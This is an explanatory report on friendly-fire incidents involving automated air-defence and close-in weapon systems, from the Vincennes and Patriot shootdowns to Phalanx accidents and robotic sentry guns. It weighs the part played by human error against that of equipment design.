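Fogarty came close to concluding that Aegis had worked correctly and human error had caused the shootdown. He rated the system's performance as excellent and wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, observed that the air-warfare officer could have seen that the plane was climbing by glancing at the console in front of him. Fogarty and Crist have a strong case on altitude, because the officers believed what a colleague told them over the machine's correct reading. That error doesn't fit the common description of the shootdown as a case of automation bias.

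The F-14 label is harder to blame on the crew alone. The supervisor should have moved the range setting, but the equipment let him attach a reply from the airfield to an aircraft that had already left. Once an operator typed the label, everyone saw it on the large screen beside accurate data.

Crowe doubted that better information would have saved the airliner. He argued that without the false code, the crew would still have treated it as an unidentified aircraft and assumed it was hostile, and that the altitude reports alone were unlikely to have decided the outcome. Crist disagreed about the altitude, writing that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". If Crowe was right, the earlier decision to presume such aircraft hostile mattered most. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported Crowe's statement that Rogers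 never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. The ship's sensors could hardly have provided that evidence, since Fogarty considered visual identification the only positive way to tell a commercial aircraft from a hostile one.

The same investigation also offers support to those who blame the machine's design. Crowe visited a mock-up of the Aegis control room and recommended putting the vital data on the large screens. Fogarty asked the navy to consider showing altitude there and to look into making the IFF unit follow the selected track. He also warned that naval weapons "often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate". Both men said the system had performed as designed, but it could still have been badly designed for a gunfight near an airport.

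Time pressure explains less of the decision to fire. Crowe argued that the airfield was too close for the crew to benefit from the extra time that long-range radar provides. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Reports that it was descending came only in the last 20 to 30 seconds, but that was still enough time for someone to look at a console.

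The Sides, a frigate without Aegis about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft and heard the report of an F-14, but its crew read the civilian code and saw the altitude rising. Two crew members recalled identifying the aircraft as a "Haj" flight, the sailors' name for this regular service, and others remembered growing excitement in the control room about a commercial aircraft. The captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat because of its path relative to his ship, the F-14's limited capability against ships, the absence of radar signals and his experience of earlier flights.

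This shows that the available facts did not force Rogers's conclusion. But the Sides's own tactical officer did not remember hearing about the Haj flight, and the published timeline records no message about it to the Vincennes. The Sides was also not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading towards it, so its captain had an easier decision to make. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of Aegis from the effect of the battle.

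Human error best explains why the crew thought the airliner was descending, while a combination of human error and poor equipment design best explains why they thought it was an F-14. Fogarty recommended no punishment. Crist gave the air-warfare officer a letter of censure for failing to check his information, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

### Airliners shot down in 2014 and 2020

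In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Watts examine Flight 655 alongside two later airliner losses and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. They argue that automation has turned air-defence operators from active controllers into passive supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". This only partly fits the Vincennes, since its crew identified the target, argued about it and launched the missiles themselves.

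The two airliner cases also show that crews can make the same kind of mistake with much less automation. On 17 July 2014, a Russian-made Buk missile fired from territory held by Russian-backed separatists destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men of helping to bring the launcher there, and thought it likely that the launcher's crew had mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. A Buk launcher can fire alone using its own radar, but its crew then sees much less of the surrounding air traffic than a cruiser's crew does.

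Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 had just left Tehran on 8 January 2020 when an Iranian Tor unit fired two missiles at it, killing 176 people. Iran was expecting American retaliation for its missile attack on bases in Iraq a few hours earlier. Iranian investigators reported that the crew had moved the unit without realigning it properly, which made its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees, so the departing airliner seemed to be approaching. They also found that the operator fired without the required approval after failing to reach his command centre. Canada's government considered this account incomplete. If the account is accurate, the Tor crew's display showed false information, unlike the displays on the Vincennes.

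### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two US Navy F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken them for anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking American ships. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile hit and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which summarises the navy's investigation, the ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

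The Gettysburg's equipment was in much worse condition than the Vincennes's had been. Link 16, the data network that shares aircraft positions, had failed for about three hours that evening, and the IFF system had been breaking down for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew on watch did not know IFF was not working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the launches. The crew believed that every friendly aircraft was back on the carrier and had the two jets tagged as "unknown".

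Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but for almost five minutes the officer supervising the strike group's battle watch gave no order to cease fire.

As in 1988, a captain decided to fire. This time the investigators condemned the decision as "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They judged it wrong given all the information available to him, and also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The navy had already relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025. The public version of the report is heavily redacted, and the press accounts do not specify which mode Aegis was in.

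The navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, weak backup among the cruiser's crew and poor cohesion across the strike group, and does not mention the equipment. But according to The War Zone, a navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault existed "across the board", not only on the cruisers. By December 2025 the navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

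## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down allied aircraft in 2003?

Patriot, the US Army's land-based missile system, classifies objects for its crew, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had to identify the approaching aircraft themselves. Patriot's wrong classifications contributed to two fatal mistakes during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq, killing its pilot. Between those dates, a Patriot radar tracked an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and fired on it.

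Most of the evidence comes from three accounts. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry into the first shootdown. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign but published only a short summary of its classified report. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) is an insider's account. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and, after 2003, led the army's efforts to make its operators more vigilant.

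### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Its computer compares the flight profile of each object the radar tracks with stored descriptions of hostile missiles, and treats the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal as further evidence that the object is such a missile. According to MIT Technology Review, it also distinguishes between types of missile, works out where they will land and displays its conclusions as icons. The crew might therefore see a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery itself.

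In 2003, Patriot's task was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range rockets. Its crews had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. A friendly aircraft should therefore have been safe unless the computer classed it as a missile, in which case the crew could have permission to fire and very little time to check.

In semi-automatic mode the crew decides whether to launch each interceptor, while in automatic mode they can only veto a launch. Operators can abort an interceptor in flight in either mode. Hawley mainly objects that automatic mode is almost all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence the computer's decisions.

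One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic for this mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone authorized it to start, Safeguard's computer largely ran the battle. Hawley considers that reasonable for a nuclear war, in which commanders would accept very high risks. But Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more crowded airspace, where the computer is more likely to misclassify what the radar detects.

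When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it against Iraq's Scuds because people could not carry out each step of a ballistic-missile engagement quickly enough. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) describes allied electronic-warfare planes that provoked a hostile response from Patriots when the planes tested their equipment. Patriots shot down no friendly aircraft in that war, and Hawley thinks the army came out of it trusting automatic mode far too much.

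### The Tornado on 23 March

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, it descended rapidly from 23,000 feet. The missile hit it at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 metres) at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, when it was still 22 March in Britain.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar picked up the aircraft. Its descent met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. The RAF inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery, and the aircraft did not reply to an IFF query. The crew had about a minute to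 decide, and they launched.

According to the Ministry of Defence, a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the classification and the launch. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. Their best explanation was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit.

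Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes for it. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. It is hard to say how much difference it made, since the suspected power failure could have disabled Mode 1 as well.

The battery was also largely cut off from the wider network. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from the network, not that its weapons fired by themselves. Investigators thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. They also criticised the planners of the aircraft's return route for not taking the Patriots'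 positions into account.

The crew were fully trained, but their training had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised recognising generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's weapons or to spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

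According to both the Ministry of Defence and US Central Command, the crew fired the missile. Central Command concluded that they did so in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement, as American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported. Neither account specifies the system's operating mode. Hawley implies that Patriots were already in automatic mode by then, in which case the crew may only have decided to let a launch go ahead. Either way, they had a chance to prevent the launch and acted as they had been trained to.

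The American and British governments differed more over the cause. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the battery: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, training, isolation and IFF procedures. A junior British defence minister told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The Americans found no negligence and disciplined nobody.

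### The F-16 that attacked a Patriot radar

There is much less evidence about the second incident. The Defense Science Board gave it one sentence, reporting that an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter first and that the pilot attacked a radar in response.

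StrategyPage, a military news site, dates the F-16 incident to 25 March. It reports that the Patriot's computer had tagged the aircraft as hostile, that the battery did not fire and that IFF did not appear to be at fault. If IFF was not at fault, the F-16 was misclassified for a different reason than the Tornado was. The F-16's pilot then made a second misidentification and decided to shoot at the battery.

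### The F/A-18 on 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what followed. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to the air-defence headquarters, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front line, reported a missile too and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit the battery was defending. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the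 headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command did not explain how so many people had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference had produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at the battalion's command post told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either didn't know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure.

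The interceptor was a PAC-3, the newer of Patriot's two missiles, which destroys a target by hitting it directly. As it nears the target's expected position, it finds the target with its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile there, but White's jet was close enough for the seeker to detect. Hawley has never believed the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

In both versions, an order from the command post led to the launch. They differ on whether anyone there meant to fire, and on whether the radars had mistaken the jet for a missile or had produced a false track, with no real object behind it. Hawley wrote 14 years later, but he had studied the shootdowns for the army and spoken to the officer who led its inquiry. His version also explains the missing speed difference, because a false track need not move at the speed of an aircraft. If the same interference affected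 both batteries, the second report did not independently confirm the first. IFF could hardly have helped if the track was false, because there would have been no transponder to answer a query.

According to Central Command, a person ordered the launch, whereas Hawley's account is that a person caused it by accident and nobody aborted the missile in flight. An army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting it, because it judged that he had enough evidence by then. Hawley considered this unfair and an obvious case of hindsight bias. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it would not discipline anyone.

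### Two errors in eleven engagements

The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Adding the Tornado and the F/A-18 gives 11 engagements, the total Hawley also uses. Two of the 11, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

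Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, and Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, which seems a very low error rate. The panel estimated that the 60 or so Patriot fire units in the region could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could be expected to kill someone.

The two rates differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered the ballistic missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If Patriot had engaged 90 missiles, with the same number of flights and the same two errors, about 2% of its engagements (2 ÷ 92) would have been against friendly aircraft. With no incoming missiles, the share would have been 100%. The 18% figure therefore depends on conditions in Iraq as well as the quality of the system, and neither rate is precise because both are based on only two errors.

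The panel similarly described the army's operating procedure for Patriot as "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, which made it a poor match for airspace with many friendly aircraft.

### Were the crews or the equipment to blame?

Hawley puts most of the blame on the army. It trained its crews to trust Patriot without question and then expected them to notice when the system was wrong. After 1991 it had also reduced the crews' experience and training. An internal inquiry criticised the army's emphasis on "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking.

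Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 working paper, and one of the investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching a reliable machine for long periods and then taking over at short notice. If the crew is also poorly trained, the weapon is in practice fully automatic, even with someone at the console.

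Other accounts place more weight on the equipment. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had spent the war with a Patriot battery, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. The Defense Science Board judged that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the will or the money to fix it. The Board also criticised Patriot's software and displays, and the weak links between air-defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone".

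Problems with the equipment explain how friendly aircraft came to be in danger, and they explain much of the Tornado's loss. A working IFF would have saved the aircraft whatever the Patriot crew's training. Without an IFF reply or a data link, even an expert crew would have had little information to judge by. They could have waited, but if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them.

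Hawley's diagnosis fits the F/A-18 better. The false track was a technical fault, but a director who understood the batteries' settings would not have given that order. The precaution that commanders added after the first shootdown also contributed to the second, because it made "ready" equivalent to "fire" and not everyone realised this.

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the Tornado, examines a similar kind of accident. It applies a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that interactions between parts of a system can cause serious accidents even when no part has failed. Investigators using her method ask why each decision made sense to the person who made it. In the F/A-18 case, they would ask why the director expected that an order to prepare would have no other effect.

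The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. SpaceNews summarized the board's view as being that Patriot had been given too much autonomy. Hawley shares much of this criticism, but he would keep automatic mode for attacks by large numbers of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot. He proposes building trust gradually by training crews on difficult cases until they know when the computer is likely to be wrong.

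### What changed afterwards

The first change came after the F/A-18 was lost. The air force, which controlled the Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came that needed intercepting, and Patriot did not fire again during the campaign. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

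The army also added checks to the chain of command that approves an engagement. Instructors began to use incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught trainees how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks that perhaps the most important change was the army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. But he found that courses had not become much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. When tests of new Patriot software departed from the script, crews still made the same kinds of mistake.

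The RAF concentrated on IFF. The commander who reviewed its inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado be given a cockpit warning for any IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The American panel also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft.

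### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, in the first days of the US-Israeli war on Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and announced an investigation. That phrase suggested a missile battery but could also include Kuwaiti fighter jets.

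Within days, people familiar with the incident blamed at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and no longer considered ground fire the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) also attributes all three losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), which draws on press reports and official statements, lists them only as friendly fire.

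Three Iranian pilots later said on state television that their raid had confused the Kuwaiti pilot (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). They had an obvious interest in taking credit. CENTCOM does not appear to have published its findings on the cause.

New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* links the Kuwait incident to artificial intelligence and recalls the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The comparison is weak if a piloted fighter was responsible. The United States also lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. The military blamed another American aircraft (Scripps News, *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'*, 2026) but has yet to release its full findings (Abraham, *Iran war*, 2026). No official finding so far attributes the loss of a friendly aircraft in this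 war to land-based air defence, so the war has no confirmed counterpart to the 2003 shootdowns.

A Patriot was, however, involved in an explosion that injured 32 people in Bahrain on 9 March. Bahrain and the United States first blamed an Iranian drone. Bahrain has since acknowledged that a Patriot missile was involved, according to a Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post. Arms Control Wonk's *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* (2026) argues from video, the pattern of damage and the absence of drone debris that a Patriot interceptor was the likelier cause, and concludes that Americans probably operated the battery. It is not known whether automation contributed.

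## What happened when guns were allowed to fire automatically?

The guns that defend warships at close range are meant mainly to fire automatically, whereas automatic mode is one of several settings available to a Patriot crew. The best known of these guns, the American Phalanx, first went to sea in 1980 aboard the aircraft carrier Coral Sea. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, navies began looking for such defences after Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in October 1967. Until then they had mostly prepared to shoot down piloted aircraft.

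### How Phalanx finds and shoots a missile

Phalanx combines a six-barrelled 20 mm gun, two radars and a computer in one mount. The upper radar turns 90 times a minute to search for targets, and the lower one follows a single target. The table uses distances from NavWeaps and assumes a missile flying at 600 mph (268 m/s), roughly the speed of a French Exocet.

| Distance from ship | Time to impact | What happens |
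|---|---|---|
| 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) | 69 seconds | The search radar detects the missile and the computer starts a track |
| 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) | 35 seconds | The computer ranks the threat and the second radar locks on |
| 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) | 14 seconds | The gun opens fire |
| 1.5 km | 6 seconds | The missile comes within the gun's maximum effective range |

The lower radar also tracks the stream of bullets. The computer compares their path with the missile's and shifts the gun until the two meet, which usually happens by the third round. The gun fires until the missile disappears from the radar or abruptly changes speed and direction as it breaks up. The computer then turns to the next threat. A full magazine lasts about 20 seconds (1,550 rounds at 4,500 a minute).

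Before any of this, the operator has switched the gun on, adjusted its speed limits if necessary and chosen a mode. A US Navy training text, *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, describes two main modes. In automatic mode the operator can only break off an engagement. Manual mode resembles the semi-automatic setting of other systems. The computer does everything up to the shot, then displays "recommend fire", and the operator fires. In stand-by the gun does not fire. Phalanx doesn't recognise IFF replies, so choosing the mode is one of the few ways a crew can protect a friendly aircraft that flies towards the ship.

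The current version has an infrared camera and can also fire at small boats, helicopters and drones. Its maker, RTX, says in *Last line of defense* that operators can identify targets by sight before engaging them. That is useful against a boat, but a crew will hardly have time to do it when a missile is 14 seconds away.

### The same idea on land and on tanks

In 2005 the US Army began using C-RAM, the trailer-mounted land version of Phalanx, at bases in Iraq. At sea, rounds that miss usually fall into the water, but over Baghdad they could fall on houses. The army therefore chose ammunition that destroys itself when its tracer burns out. It also narrowed the list of targets. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, C-RAM engages only incoming projectiles, mainly because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is greater on land.

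C-RAM's reported record is good, though part of it comes from the manufacturer, Raytheon. According to NavWeaps, a company spokesman credited the weapon with defeating 105 attacks by 2008. At the ICRC's 2016 meeting, a speaker said nobody had reported any collateral damage from it in 11 years. The record is good partly because a mortar shell follows an arc that no aircraft flies, so the two are hard to confuse.

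Active protection systems do a similar job for armoured vehicles, with even less time. A sensor on the vehicle detects an approaching rocket or missile, a computer works out whether it will hit, and a launcher fires at it, using small metal balls in the case of Israel's Trophy. Boulanin and Verbruggen identified 17 such designs and found that all of them carry out the whole sequence alone. They cite an estimate that a system needing 300 milliseconds to react could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away. The crew can switch the system off but has no time to approve each shot. Crews normally leave Trophy on for a whole journey, so one decision covers every shot it fires. The main danger is to soldiers and civilians near the vehicle. The ICRC meeting heard of no reported civilian casualties from Trophy, which Israel had used in Gaza in 2014,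 but concern about bystanders was one reason the US military had fielded no such system by 2017.

### Three accidents with Phalanx

The navy's rounds are solid metal and do not self-destruct. They are effective against missiles out to about 1.5 km but can fly about 5.5 km, so they can hit a ship well beyond the target.

In October 1989 the American amphibious ship El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone off the US east coast. The gun hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of another ship, the Iwo Jima, killing an officer and wounding a sailor. The gun probably fired again because its computer had not counted the drone as destroyed. A damaged drone that falls in one piece may neither vanish from the radar nor change course sharply enough to meet the computer's test for a kill. The usual short account implies that the gun was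 in automatic mode, but leaves out what its operator was doing and whether there was time to stop the second burst. The exercise's planners had also allowed another ship to be within range of the gun.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Silkworm missile flew towards a group of ships that included the American battleship Missouri, the frigate Jarrett and the British destroyer Gloucester. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips meant to decoy the missile. According to NavWeaps, the Jarrett's Phalanx gun was in "automatic target acquisition mode" and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, about 5 km away, without injuring anyone. The Gloucester shot down the Silkworm with a missile.

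NavWeaps calls this a malfunction without identifying the fault. That is plausible, because a drifting cloud should have been much too slow to pass the gun's speed test. As far as is known, the operator only left the gun in automatic, which is easy to defend when a missile is approaching. The ships' positions were a separate problem, because Phalanx's software and mechanical stops prevent it from firing into its own ship but did not protect the Missouri.

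The third accident happened in manual mode. On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was practising with its Phalanx about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii, and an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing the target. The radar locked on to the aircraft instead, and the gun shot it down. Both crew members ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up. Early reports suggested a mechanical fault, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. But Japanese investigators blamed the gunnery officer, who had ordered the gun to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position. They also faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

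American officials said the towed target was about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said it was 100 metres behind. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, the American figure would have put the target roughly 25 seconds behind, so the officer only had to wait. The Japanese figure would have put it about half a second behind, which would have made the exercise reckless whoever gave the order.

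Gunners had made this kind of mistake long before Phalanx. The NavWeaps article includes its writer's recollection of a 1967 exercise in which an older American fire-control radar locked on to the tow cable and began following it towards the aircraft. On the Yugiri, the person who had to approve the shot approved the wrong target.

### USS Stark, where the gun did not fire

People who argue for leaving the Phalanx gun in automatic usually cite the attack on the American frigate Stark. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter hit the ship with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the official inquiry, found that the Phalanx was in stand-by throughout the attack. The U.S. Navy (2018) has released a censored copy of the inquiry.

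The crew had known about the fighter for about an hour. At about 20:50 the technician responsible for the Phalanx left his console to go to the toilet. A senior technician had given permission, but neither told the officer in charge of the watch. At 21:03 a radar operator asked to send the fighter a standard warning, and the officer replied, "No, wait." Two minutes later the fighter turned towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles, and nobody noticed at first. It launched its first missile at about 21:07. The officer saw the turn on radar at around the same time and began sending for people and issuing warnings, but the missile struck at 21:09.

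Three days after the attack, the captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew had been switching the gun from manual to automatic when the missile hit, and that he had been in the command centre. Sharp's team, which cross-examined the witnesses, found that nobody had even put the gun in manual and that Brindel had been in his cabin. Brindel later blamed the ship's radars and electronics, as the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* reported.

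His reason for avoiding automatic mode was more persuasive. He explained in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the gun might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. Many such aircraft flew over the Gulf. Iraq was almost an ally, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* counts 330 similar Iraqi missions there in the previous nine months. A captain there had to weigh an unlikely attack against the risk of killing a friendly pilot.

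Automatic mode might not have saved the Stark. Its Phalanx gun had intermittently failed a test because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it since 22 March. The missiles came from near the edge of the area the gun could cover, and the ship never turned to give it a clear shot. The Naval Institute thought the Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if the crew had put it in automatic and turned the ship. Sources close to the investigation told reporters that they had no evidence the gun would have failed to fire.

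The attack also doesn't show that the gun had to fire without approval. In manual mode, with someone at the console, it should at least have raised an alarm and recommended firing. The operator would then have had a few seconds to respond, which may or may not have been enough. The Stark had neither automatic fire nor an operator ready to act. Less than 14 months later, the crew of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake in the same region by mistaking an airliner for an attacker.

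### The "robot cannon" at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and wounded 14 others during an exercise at the army's training centre at Lohatla. The gun was an Oerlikon GDF, a Swiss-designed weapon with two 35 mm barrels. A radar and fire-control computer can aim it, and powered drives turn it.

Within days, news reports described a "robot cannon" that had gone out of control. An army spokesman said that the computerised gun appeared to have jammed and then opened fire uncontrollably. South African newspapers reported that it had emptied two 250-round magazines while a young officer tried to stop it. Some reports said a software fault was possible. An engineer who had worked on upgrades of such guns in the 1990s recalled seeing one swing out of control during trials.

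In early 2008, the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, announced that the military inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. According to press accounts, a small pin had broken, and the gun swung round while firing and hit soldiers at the neighbouring guns. Accounts of the exercise indicate that the crew was using the gun manually against a target on the ground. If so, no computer had chosen the soldiers as targets or mistaken them for aircraft.

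The reports also differ on how long the gun fired, which affects whether anyone could have stopped it. Its two barrels together fire about 18 rounds a second. Emptying both magazines would have taken nearly half a minute, long enough for someone to try to cut the power. Later accounts describe a burst of 15 to 20 rounds, which would have lasted about a second.

Lohatla still appears in discussions of autonomous weapons, but it is a poor example because nobody has produced evidence that software selected a target. Some doubt about the cause is reasonable, since the army ran the inquiry itself and most of what the public knows of it comes from the minister's announcement. The accident does show that a powerful gun that moves under its own power is dangerous whether or not a computer is aiming it.

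### Guns aimed at people

In a 2017 survey, Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models of robotic sentry gun, two South Korean and one Israeli. Each uses ordinary and infrared cameras to monitor an area for human heat and movement. Since then, little public evidence has emerged about how armies use these guns.

Samsung completed the SGR-A1 gun in 2006 for South Korea's border with the North. It could reportedly recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender. The technical press reported at the time that it had an automatic firing mode, but a company spokesman said in 2010 that it could watch automatically but not fire automatically. Boulanin and Verbruggen's sources likewise describe a gun that alerts a control centre, where at least two people, an operator and a commander, take over. A participant at the ICRC meeting also said that the Korean guns needed a person to fire them. The meeting's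 rules kept speakers anonymous, so it is unclear whether this participant had direct knowledge.

Sources disagree even about where the gun was deployed. The American military newspaper Stars and Stripes reported in 2010 that South Korea had deployed armed robots in the Demilitarized Zone, the strip between the two Koreas. Boulanin and Verbruggen say neither Korean model was ever deployed there, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons in the zone. They report trials of the SGR-A1 in Iraq and Afghanistan and list it as retired. The gun may have had an automatic mode that South Korea never used, but no public test or official document settles the question.

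**Super aEgis II.** The capability of this weapon, which the South Korean company DODAAM completed in 2010, is in much less doubt. It has a 12.7 mm machine gun and can reportedly detect a person 3 km away by day and 2.2 km away at night. DODAAM designed it to detect a person, issue a spoken warning and fire, all without an operator. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the weapon and then give the command to shoot. DODAAM also kept two other modes, one in which the weapon fires under supervision and one in which it fires with no real-time supervision.

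DODAAM has said that all its customers use the mode that requires approval. The reported customers include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which use the gun to guard air bases and other important sites. The company has an interest in reassuring people, and nobody outside these armed forces appears to have checked its claim. Customers could also change the setting later.

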